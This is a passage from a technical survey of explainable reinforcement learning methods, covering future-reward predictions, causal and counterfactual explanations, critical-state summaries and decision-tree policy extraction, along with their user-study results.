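These scores come from one training seed, so the gains may be due to chance, but there is no sign that performance fell. Across three seeds and a range of settings, the retrained agents approached their teachers' scores, and increasing N did not make them worse. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second compared with 274. The explanations also describe the retrained agent rather than its teacher, and although the two play about equally well, they may choose different actions in any given state.

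Towers and colleagues plotted the next 40 expected rewards. In Space Invaders, these peaked every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot. The peaks were sharp 6 and 15 steps ahead and spread out after about 23. Because the agents trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and these games give only positive rewards, Towers and colleagues read each expected reward as the probability of scoring at that step. These probabilities do not show how steps are related. Two neighbouring steps at 0.5 could mean one certain reward with uncertain timing, or two separate rewards, each with an even chance.

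In Seaquest, the difference between "fire" and "do nothing" had one positive and one negative spike, then stayed close to zero. Firing earned the reward slightly sooner and changed little else. A single difference between action values would not distinguish this from a small lasting advantage.

The split also allows a separate saliency map for each future reward. In one Breakout frame, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball and the map for the reward 40 steps ahead highlighted the bricks, as one might expect. But in a frame from the end of a game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why.

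People found these predictions hard to use. In a later study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. With a text summary and plot of the next 40 expected rewards, people were right 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Most of the gain came from an agent trained to lose lives, the only one with negative rewards. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time and averaged about 30% on the other three. Of the four types of explanation tested, this one was also rated lowest for ease and understanding.

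### Building predictions into the agent's choice

An agent can also use predictions about the future directly when it chooses an action. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built an agent that does this with general value functions. These work like ordinary action values, but add up any feature a designer picks, such as fuel use or damage to a base. The embedded self-prediction (ESP) model computes the action value from these predictions alone:

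Q(s,a) = C(Q_F(s,a))

where Q_F is the list of predictions and C is a learned function that combines them. The predictions have to describe the agent's own policy, which in turn depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues train both together but keep the updates separate. C learns from rewards, as in a DQN, while Q_F learns only to predict the features. Training C therefore can't change what the predictions mean.

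Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up. With a more complicated C, it is less clear how much each prediction contributes to the gap between two actions. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which move in a straight line from the foil's predictions to the chosen action's and average the slope of C along the way:

contributionᵢ = (predictionᵢ for the chosen action − predictionᵢ for the foil) × average slopeᵢ

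Suppose C multiplies two predictions, which are 3 and 2 for the chosen action and 1 and 1 for the foil, so the action values are 6 and 1. Along the straight line between these two pairs of predictions, C has an average slope of 1.5 for the first prediction and 2 for the second. The contributions are therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2, which add up to the gap of 5. An MSX can then shorten the list of contributions. The split depends on using a straight line, and the points along it may not correspond to any real action.

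Over ten training runs, ESP agents ended up about as good as DQN agents in Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft 2, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent.

The explanations also revealed two flaws. Near the right-hand edge of the Cart Pole track, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image state, near the left-hand edge, it still pushed left, which would take the cart off the track. The MSX there consisted of predictions about the pole's angle, so the agent had not learned how much the left edge mattered. In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it added only one building to the lane under attack. The damage it expected to inflict in the other lane dominated its choice. Lin and colleagues think the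 agent had never lost to such an attack in training.

ESP explanations are faithful in the sense that the agent computes its action values only from the predictions used in the explanation. But designers have to supply features that are both meaningful and sufficient for good play, and the explanation does not show what each prediction is based on. *LM-X* (2026), which describes a robot policy with built-in predictions of progress and upcoming events, warns that such predictions may rely on clues like camera motion or episode timing. Its predictions are also less tightly linked to actions than ESP's. They influence what the robot does, but a sensible prediction does not prove that it determined the action.

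### Explaining a policy without retraining it

Another approach leaves the agent alone and works out what its policy will lead to. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, do this with a model of the environment's transitions, either given or learned. The user might ask why an agent goes up and then right instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. Their method turns the user's alternative into a policy by adding a bonus to the learned values:

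Q_foil(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_user(s,a)

The bonus favours the actions in the question and shrinks with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. The method then simulates both policies, translates the states into concepts such as "next to a trap", and reports the outcomes that occur under only one policy.

In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants preferred explanations of whole policies to explanations of single actions. This may be because the example was a small grid where the best next action was usually obvious. The survey did not test whether the explanations improved understanding.

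*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* criticises this method because it needs a model and follows only the most likely path. In the paper's version of Taxi, each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic while still using fuel. The most likely path has no delays, but the chance of making ten moves without a delay is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Temporal policy decomposition (TPD) instead learns the probability of each event at each future step. For a given policy, it learns a series of values Q_h that count an outcome o over the next h steps only:

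Q_h(s,a) ← Q_h(s,a) + η[o + γQ_h₋₁(s′,a′) − Q_h(s,a)]

Here a′ is the action that the explained policy picks in s′, and Q₀ is zero. Each horizon learns from the one below it. The expected outcome at step h is then

(Q_h − Q_h₋₁) / γʰ⁻¹

For action B in the two-action example, Q₁ and Q₂ are 0 and Q₃ is 1.62, so the expected reward at the third step is 1.62 / 0.81 = 2. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the result is the probability of that event.

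The actions in the training data can come from any policy that explores enough, so TPD can also learn about actions the agent would not take. In Taxi, its predictions changed sharply between two states that differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and finish after step 23. In another state, the agent preferred to move south despite a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east carried a comparable risk and meant a longer trip. Seeing this, a designer might decide that the penalty for running out of fuel was too small.

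The predictions were usually accurate but sometimes far off. Compared with exact probabilities, the mean squared errors were all below 0.0006, so the typical error was less than 0.025. The largest errors ranged from 0.12 for drop-offs after actions the policy chose to 0.78 for movement after actions it did not choose. A contrastive explanation always needs predictions for an action the agent did not choose, so the larger errors can affect it.

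### What each method requires

| Method | What it predicts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Belief maps | Visits to each state and action | Recording during the agent's training |
| TRD | Reward at each step | Retraining with a larger output |
| ESP | Totals of chosen features | Training a new agent, with features from a designer |
| Expected consequences | Most likely path, in concepts | A model of the environment, and definitions of the concepts |
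| TPD | Outcome or event at each step | Further experience in the environment |

TPD avoids retraining the agent, but learning the explanations in Taxi took 5 million steps, ten times as many as learning the policy. The results come from a small environment where a table can store all the values.

With a simulator, the simplest option is to run the policy many times from the same state for each action of interest and average the results for each action. This needs no training, but it requires returning to the exact state to try a different action, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. *TalkToAgent* uses a simulator to split the value by both reward type and time. Its developers chose this method because it works on an already trained agent, which in their case controls the water levels in a set of connected tanks.

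A learned model can replace the simulator, but its errors build up over long simulations. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared predictions from running an agent in a learned model with predictions from the agent's internal computations. When the learned model was inaccurate, the plans of agents that plan explicitly predicted future actions more reliably than simulation did. Results for predicting events were mixed.

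Belief maps, TRD and ESP describe the estimates an agent learned, while simulation and TPD describe what its policy leads to, even if that differs from the estimates. In the lost Tug of War game, the ESP model showed why the agent neglected the lane under attack. A simulation against the new opponent would have shown the base falling, but from that alone a developer would know only that the choice was bad, not which prediction to correct.

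## Causal and counterfactual answers to "why this action and not that one?"

Someone watching a StarCraft II agent may want to know why it built a supply depot, which allows a larger army, instead of barracks, which train soldiers. Learning that the supply depot had a slightly higher action value won't help them much. A better answer might explain how supply depots contribute to victory, describe a situation in which the agent would have built barracks, or show what would have happened if it had built barracks in this one.

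### Tracing an action to its goal

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answer such questions with an action influence model. This model extends the structural causal model, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for computing each variable from its causes. The extension labels each arrow with an action, because a cause may have its effect only if the agent takes that action.

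Their simplified version of StarCraft II has nine state variables and four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training soldiers and attacking. Supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains some, so one equation is

soldiers = F_train(supply depots, barracks)

A variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. The variables with no outgoing arrows in the graph are the ones that bring reward, which here are the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

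A person draws the graph, and regression fits the equations to experience stored during the agent's training. Each stored step updates only the equations for the action taken. For example, a step in which the agent built a supply depot updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

To answer "why build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards:

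supply depots → soldiers → enemy units and buildings destroyed

In a larger graph this chain could be very long, so the minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable (the immediate reason for the action), the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. The chain above already has only these parts.

Answering "why not build barracks?" takes three steps:

1. Find the short chain for the chosen action and the current value of each variable in it.
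2. Find the chain for the foil, and the values the variables would have if the foil were the better choice.
3. Keep the variables whose values differ, and add the rewards of the chosen action.

The last step applies Lipton's Difference Condition. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The counterfactual version differs only in having 3 supply depots, so the explanation contrasts 1 depot with 3. A template then produces a sentence explaining that the agent prefers a supply depot to have more of them, since its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

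The sentence omits the most useful information, that the agent would have built barracks if it had had three depots. It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. The formal definition simulates the foil's chain forwards from barracks to soldiers to the rewards, and supply depots are not in that chain. The paper's informal description, in which the counterfactual contains the best conditions for choosing the foil, fits the example better.

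Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. One group saw only videos of the agent playing. A second also saw which variables an action was likely to increase, and the other two saw either simple or more detailed causal explanations. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

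| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, simple | 10.90 |

The simple causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034), but the detailed causal explanations did not. The effect is modest, since someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

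### Actions that make other actions possible

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first examined how people explain the behaviour of agents. Thirty people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' actions. They often mentioned a future action, for example saying that an agent built barracks so that it could train soldiers later. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, the water allows ice to form, and the ice causes an accident.

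The paper adds these chains to action influence models. A recurrent neural network trained on sequences of the agent's states and actions predicts the distal action, which is the later action that depends most on the current one. When the agent trains soldiers instead of building barracks, the explanation is that it has fewer soldiers than the best number, 18, and needs more before it can attack.

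In a study with 90 people, each person saw three scenarios: one with no explanation, one with a causal explanation and one with a distal explanation. In a battle scenario, 60% of predictions were correct with distal explanations and 38% with none. In a rescue mission, the figures were 80% and 62%. Both differences were significant, but distal explanations were not significantly better than causal ones in either scenario.

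They were much better in a third scenario, where the person and the agent had to build something together: 81% of answers were correct with distal explanations, 50% with causal ones and 46% with none. But people had to choose their own next action, and an explanation that names the action the agent is preparing for may nearly give them the answer.

### Does the graph explain the agent?

The 2020 paper also raises an objection to action influence models. Their equations describe how the environment responds to actions, so they can show why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. A badly trained agent and a good one could get the same explanation for the same action.

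The paper's method trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent, with no more leaves than there are actions. An explanation includes only variables that the tree used to reach the action and that also lie on the causal chain. The table shows how often each model predicted the agent's next action. The causal equations predict it indirectly, by assuming that the agent takes the action with the largest predicted effect.

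| Environment | Causal equations (best of three types) | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree matches the agent more closely in every environment tested, but its predictions in Lunar Lander are still wrong more than a quarter of the time. Because the tree is a surrogate, even its correct predictions may rely on different variables from the ones the agent used.

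The other main objection is that someone has to draw the graph. Madumal and colleagues reply that stating which variable affects which is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that data can test these assumptions. This is reasonable for nine variables. The 2020 paper used hand-drawn graphs for all six environments, but it concedes that drawing them by hand may not be feasible in larger domains.

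*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes this step by discovering the graph from data, and it also works with continuous actions. It still requires a list of the environment's variables in advance. This list is easy to supply for a StarCraft II game with named quantities, but an agent that learns from pixels doesn't have one.

### Changing the state until the action changes

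Given a state s in which the agent takes action a, a counterfactual state is the most similar state in which the agent would take a chosen alternative a′. It doesn't require a causal graph. In Space Invaders, for example, an agent that moves left and shoots might move right instead if one alien were missing. A saliency map could highlight that alien but would not show that removing it changes the action. Researchers can also test a critic by making such edits and checking how its value estimate changes.

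Finding the smallest change is not enough, because neural networks can respond to changes that people cannot see. The altered image also has to look like the game. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train several networks to produce such images:

1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this, so the numbers keep only what is irrelevant to the choice.
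2. A generator learns to rebuild the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities, because the rest of its input no longer contains that information.
3. Another network compresses the agent's own internal representation of the screen into a smoother space, where small moves are more likely to correspond to real situations.
4. To explain a choice, the method searches this space for a nearby point at which the agent prefers a′. It then gives the generator the action probabilities from that point, with the original 16 numbers.

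With z₀ as the starting point, the search in the last step minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′|z))

The first term keeps the change small and the second raises the probability of the alternative.

Some counterfactual states could not occur in the game. One image from Seaquest shows two submarines, although the player only ever has one. Thirty people rated how real Space Invaders images looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The counterfactual states averaged 4.00 and real screens 4.97, a difference that was not statistically significant.

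Olson and colleagues then tested whether counterfactual states could help people find a faulty agent. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another that could not see its own ship. The two scored about equally. After watching videos of both, 17 of 30 people (57%) correctly picked the faulty agent, and after seeing counterfactual states 27 did (90%). Eighteen also identified what the agent could not see, which nobody had done from the videos.

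A second group of 30 people saw real screens, chosen by similarity from 25 million stored frames, in which the agent had taken a different action. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, but the drop was not significant. Even with so many frames, the closest match often differed in many ways, so people could not tell which difference mattered.

This was an easy test for counterfactual states because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's images, so people only had to notice which object stayed the same.

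### Do the images change the action?

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) gave the generated images back to the agents and found that those from Olson and colleagues' method produced the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. Olson and colleagues' method finds a point where the agent prefers a′, but nothing in its training ensures that the agent also prefers a′ when shown the finished image. Saulières shows an example from Ms. Pac-Man in which the player's character is missing.

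Huber and colleagues treat the problem as image translation, like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. They group screens by the action the agent takes in them and train a generator to turn a screen from one group into one that fits another. A second network classifies the result as real or generated and predicts which action it belongs to. The generator must also recover the original screen from the translated one, which discourages unnecessary changes.

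These images produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, a large improvement. One reason for the remaining failures may be that the generator learns from a network that imitates the agent's choices, not from the agent itself. The test also filled the agent's input with four copies of each generated frame instead of the usual four successive frames, so nothing on the screen appeared to move.

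In a user study, people saw five important moments from each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents and had to say which object mattered most to each agent. The agents had learned from different rewards, which led one to hunt blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to avoid ghosts.

| Explanation | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
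| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL was significantly better than both alternatives. But it did not help people choose the agent that would survive longer or score more points, and people were no more satisfied with it than with no explanation. Some complained about visual flaws in the images. Choosing an agent also requires knowing the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, although hunting blue ghosts may earn more points.

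### States the agent could actually reach

Even a realistic counterfactual image may show a state the agent could not have reached. For example, if a car crashes in the middle lane, a counterfactual image might show it avoiding the crash in the left lane. If another vehicle was already in the left lane, the car could not have moved there, even though the two images differ by only one lane change. Conversely, one action can change many features at once, so states that look very different may be only one action apart.

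Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose a′. They score each sequence by three costs:

- **Reachability:** the number of actions in the sequence.
- **Fidelity:** 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions, based on a softmax over its action values.
- **Stochastic certainty:** 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose a′ at the end, given everything random in the environment.

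The method runs a tree search over possible futures and picks the valid state with the lowest weighted total. Fidelity matters because a reachable state may still misrepresent how the agent behaves. For example, if an agent needs a key to open a door and always prefers the blue key, it is misleading to explain that it would have gone to the door after collecting the red key.

The costs overlap because the fidelity cost also penalises long sequences. If the agent would take each of ten actions with probability 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of only 0.35. The fidelity cost also changes with the scale of the rewards, as SARFA scores do. In tests on two small grid games, people understood and predicted agents better with these explanations than with those from GANterfactual-RL.

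A reachable counterfactual describes what could happen next to make the agent choose a′, whereas Olson and colleagues' images show what would have to be different now. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) look backwards from a failure. They replay the last few steps and search for a similar sequence of actions that would have avoided it, preferring small, late changes that work under varied conditions.

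In a highway simulation, ACTER found such a sequence for 89% of 247 crashes. Sixty people then studied ten crashes. Half of the participants saw these sequences, and the other half saw only which past action to change. On new crashes, the two groups picked the right action about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%) and rarely found a way to prevent the crash (17.0% and 18.5%), but the group that saw the sequences was significantly more confident that they understood the agent.

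### A comparison on a bike-sharing system

Most of these tests used games, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulated bike-sharing network, where a PPO agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. One method is GANterfactual-RL, adapted to take 38 numerical features instead of images. The other three are versions of RACCER, including Advance, which replaces the tree search with a faster evolutionary search, and Rewind, which applies the evolutionary search to past actions. The table shows the results for 100 states.

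| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after more than half a day of training, and almost a fifth of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. The RACCER versions avoid such states by searching the simulator, but this requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state. Three minutes may also be too long to wait for an answer when an operator wants to know why the agent has just done something odd.

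The number of features changed may matter more. An explanation that changes more than half of 38 features does little to show which ones made the difference, and only the slowest method changed far fewer. The comparison also accepted any different action as the alternative, so it did not test whether the methods can answer "why not this particular action?". Gajcin and colleagues ran no user study.

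### Counterfactuals the agent has never seen

If a counterfactual state is unlike anything in training, the agent's response to it may do little to explain the original choice. Two submarines might change the action only because the network never encountered them in training. Searching a simulator rules out impossible states but not unfamiliar ones, since an agent can reach many states that it never visited in training. RACCER's fidelity cost helps by favouring sequences the agent would probably follow.

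*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) deliberately shows how an agent behaves from unfamiliar states, of the kind it will face after training but may never reach in its usual episodes. The videos looked more informative than those from other methods, but people identified the agent's behaviour correctly only 36.4% of the time, when guessing would have given 33.3%.

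### Showing what the other action would have led to

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that keeps the state the same and changes the action. In a simulator, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps. A video shows the result alongside what the agent actually did. In a highway simulation, a red rectangle shows where the agent's car would have been. It starts on top of the actual car and moves away as the two trajectories diverge.

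To decide which moments to show, COViz compares the agent's value estimates at the end of the two futures:

importance(s) = |V(state after the chosen action and k steps) − V(state after the foil and k steps)|

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on agents trained with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which rewards each agent prioritised. In the first study, 115 people each saw one of three types of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw all three.

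| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the two explanations was significantly better than using either alone in both studies, perhaps because the bars show what the agent expects to gain and the videos show what that looks like on the road. The benefit of each explanation alone is less clear. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but their sample question offers a choice between two rewards, so guessing would be right half the time.

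In the second study, the combination was the most effective option, but 53% of participants ranked it last and some found it confusing. COViz was ranked first by 57%.

Changing a single action may also have little effect. Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing moments where the action values differed most, but the agent usually corrected the forced action at once, and the two futures looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which would make the difference easier to see. But this would take the agent further from the behaviour it learned, and someone would have to choose the alternative sequence.

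## Finding the decisions that matter in a policy

Most choices an agent makes hardly affect how an episode ends. A car on an empty road can drift a little to either side, while a car behind a braking lorry has to slow down. Nobody has time to examine every decision, so several methods use the agent's own values to pick out the few that matter. The simplest measure is the action-value gap, the difference between the best and the worst action value in a state:

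I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), over all actions a

Other methods subtract the second-best value or the average value instead of the worst. Suppose a car has four possible actions in each of three situations:

| Situation | Action values | Best − worst | Best − second-best | Best − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 8, 7.9, 7.8, 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Another car alongside | 8, 7.9, 7.8, 0 | 8 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
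| Only one way to avoid a crash | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

All three measures give the empty road a low score, but they differ on the car alongside. Best minus worst scores it as high as the near-crash, although three of the four actions are fine. It also tends to grow with the number of actions, because a larger set is more likely to include a terrible one.

### Summaries made of important moments

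*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) makes short video summaries of an agent using the gap between the best and worst action values in each state. The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps five clips, each built around a state with a large gap. When it finds a state with a larger gap than one in the summary, it replaces the clip with the smallest gap. Each clip covers 40 states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers can see what led to the decision and what followed.

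The five largest gaps may all come from near-identical situations. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state has a larger gap. This leaves room for less important situations that look different.

Amir and Amir showed people clips of Ms. Pac-Man agents of varying skill and asked them to choose one to play on their behalf. People chose the better agent significantly more often after seeing HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after seeing random clips or the first clips of play, and a variant of HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices further. Selecting which moments to show therefore helped people beyond simply watching the agent play.

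Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had a more specific purpose, which was to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take over from it. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

max Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over all actions > t

where t is a threshold. A second definition needs only the policy, and counts a state as critical if the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, falls below a threshold. This works best for agents trained with an extra reward for acting randomly. Such an agent has a reason to be decisive only where the choice matters, whereas ordinary training can produce an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, so that every state looks critical.

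A person who sees a robot's critical states can find three kinds of error. The robot may treat a harmless situation as critical, fail to treat a dangerous one as critical, or detect the danger but take the wrong action. Huang and colleagues tested how people react to each error by showing 72 people made-up sets of critical states for the game Pong. Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced people's trust (p < 0.0001). The other two errors did not reduce trust significantly, although a missing critical state may be the most dangerous error, because the robot does not detect that it needs to act.

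In their main study, 60 people judged two driving policies. One averaged a crash every 700 time steps and the other every 640, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Some people saw ten critical states from each policy, and others saw a one-minute video or random states. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

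### Summaries with reward bars

A summary shows what an agent does at important moments but not which rewards it expects. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined summaries with the reward bars described earlier, which split an action's value by type of reward. They ran one study with 127 people on a highway simulation and another with 159 people on Ms. Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. They saw either HIGHLIGHTS moments or moments sampled at random from the agent's play, with or without the bars.

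Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped in Ms. Pac-Man but not on the highway, where Septon and colleagues suspect that agents have too few ways to differ. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped with agents whose top two priorities were close, such as a driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, or a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills:

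| What people saw | Correct about the fast driver | Correct about the ghost hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Septon and colleagues picked out these cases after finding no overall effect, so they are only suggestive.

The bars came from HRA, so they may not accurately predict what the agent will collect, but they still show roughly what it values, which was all the task required. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers determined the correct answers partly by looking at the agents' action values, so the bars displayed some of the evidence used to determine those answers.

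### When the gap misleads

The agent's mistakes carry over into all these measures. If an agent has not learned that running a red light is dangerous, its action values at a red light will be close together, and a summary will leave red lights out. The viewer then has to notice the omission. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowing the task and correctly guessing which other situations the agent treats as critical. Best minus worst also depends on the value of the worst action, which a trained agent rarely takes and may estimate poorly.

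It is less clear what to conclude when an agent performs well but its critical states make no sense. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a policy should not be trusted because it will probably fail in situations outside its training, but they did not test this.

Many agents, including most PPO agents, also have no action values to compare. With a simulator, one can estimate them by trying each action for one step and adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. Otherwise one has to use the policy's probabilities, which may not show how much reward a mistake would lose. In agents trained with the extra reward for randomness, the difference between two actions' log probabilities is, in theory, proportional to the difference in their values. This is not guaranteed for other agents. Even with that training, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable, because a policy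 can learn tricks that raise its entropy without really acting more randomly.

The most basic limitation of summarising exceptional moments is that they show little about ordinary behaviour. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents' summaries may look the same because the agents act alike in their most important states, even if their overall ability differs greatly. If the summaries show different situations, a viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's situations. The paper instead summarises the states where the two agents disagree.

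Language models offer another way to cover ordinary play. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of each of seven agents in small grid worlds, turned every observation and action into text, and had GPT-4 Turbo write a summary. One summary described an agent that turns towards the nearest key or door and usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, which agrees with its measured average of about 20. The summaries broadly matched those of six experts. People preferred the summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents from them at least as well as from the videos. The method needs a program that can describe the environment accurately in words, which is easy for a grid of keys and doors.

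### Time steps that decided an outcome

A large gap between action values means that a mistake would greatly reduce the expected return, but the decision may not have determined how the episode ended. For example, a driver may brake correctly at ten red lights, where braking is critical, and then lose a race because of a turn that looked harmless. To explain the result, we need to find the time steps that the final reward depended on.

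EDGE, a method from 2021, finds important time steps by learning from many recorded episodes. It trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward from the agent's states and actions, designed so that a person can read off how much each time step contributes to the prediction. EDGE doesn't need the agent's action values, but the steps that help predict the reward may not be the ones that caused it. For example, a score on the screen could predict victory very well without causing it.

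StateMask (2023) instead trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the agent act or to force a random action. The mask learns to force as many random actions as it can while keeping the final reward close to what the agent would normally earn. The critical steps are those where it lets the agent act. This resembles Huang and colleagues' comparison with random action, but it measures the effect by continuing the game rather than relying on the agent's estimates. It also works for agents that have only a policy, but it needs a good deal of extra play in a simulator. The mask can also miss an important step if another step could make up for it. For example, if a player has two chances to score and needs only one, the mask can force random actions during either chance, although both may matter to someone who wants to know how the agent wins.

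### Copying a policy into a decision tree

The gap can also improve a readable copy of an agent. Plain imitation treats copying as supervised learning, with states as inputs and the agent's actions as labels. The standard algorithm, DAGGER, fits a copy to recorded play, lets the copy play, labels the new states with the actions the original agent would take, and fits again. Because it counts every mismatch equally, it is poorly suited to tasks where a few decisions matter far more than the rest.

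Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use an example like this one to prove that plain imitation can prefer a copy of an agent that earns much less than another copy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The right-hand end gives a reward of 11.5, the left-hand end gives 0, and a side door just before the left-hand end gives 12. The original agent walks left and takes the door. Plain imitation prefers a copy that always goes left, which matches the original at every step but one and earns 0, to a copy that always goes right, which matches it almost nowhere but earns 11.5.

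A better loss charges each decision of the copy by how much value it gives up:

loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, the copy's action)

Added up over an episode, these charges equal the return that the copy loses, 12 for the copy that goes left and 0.5 for the one that goes right. This loss is difficult to optimise directly, so their method, VIPER, uses a simpler weight for each state:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), over all actions a

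For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, VIPER weights each state by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. It samples training states in proportion to these weights, fits an ordinary decision tree to them, and repeats the process as DAGGER does.

The simpler weight would not solve the corridor problem, however, because it treats every mismatch as if the copy had made the worst possible mistake. In Bastani and colleagues' version, trying an unavailable action ends the episode with nothing, so the gap is 12 at every step. Weighting by the gap then changes nothing, and the copy that always goes left still wins.

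It works well in practice all the same. In Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed far smaller trees than plain imitation for the same score:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can check them. For a simplified Pong, their method, VIPER, copied a network's policy into a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. After they added one rule to the tree, the solver proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the mistake to the network.

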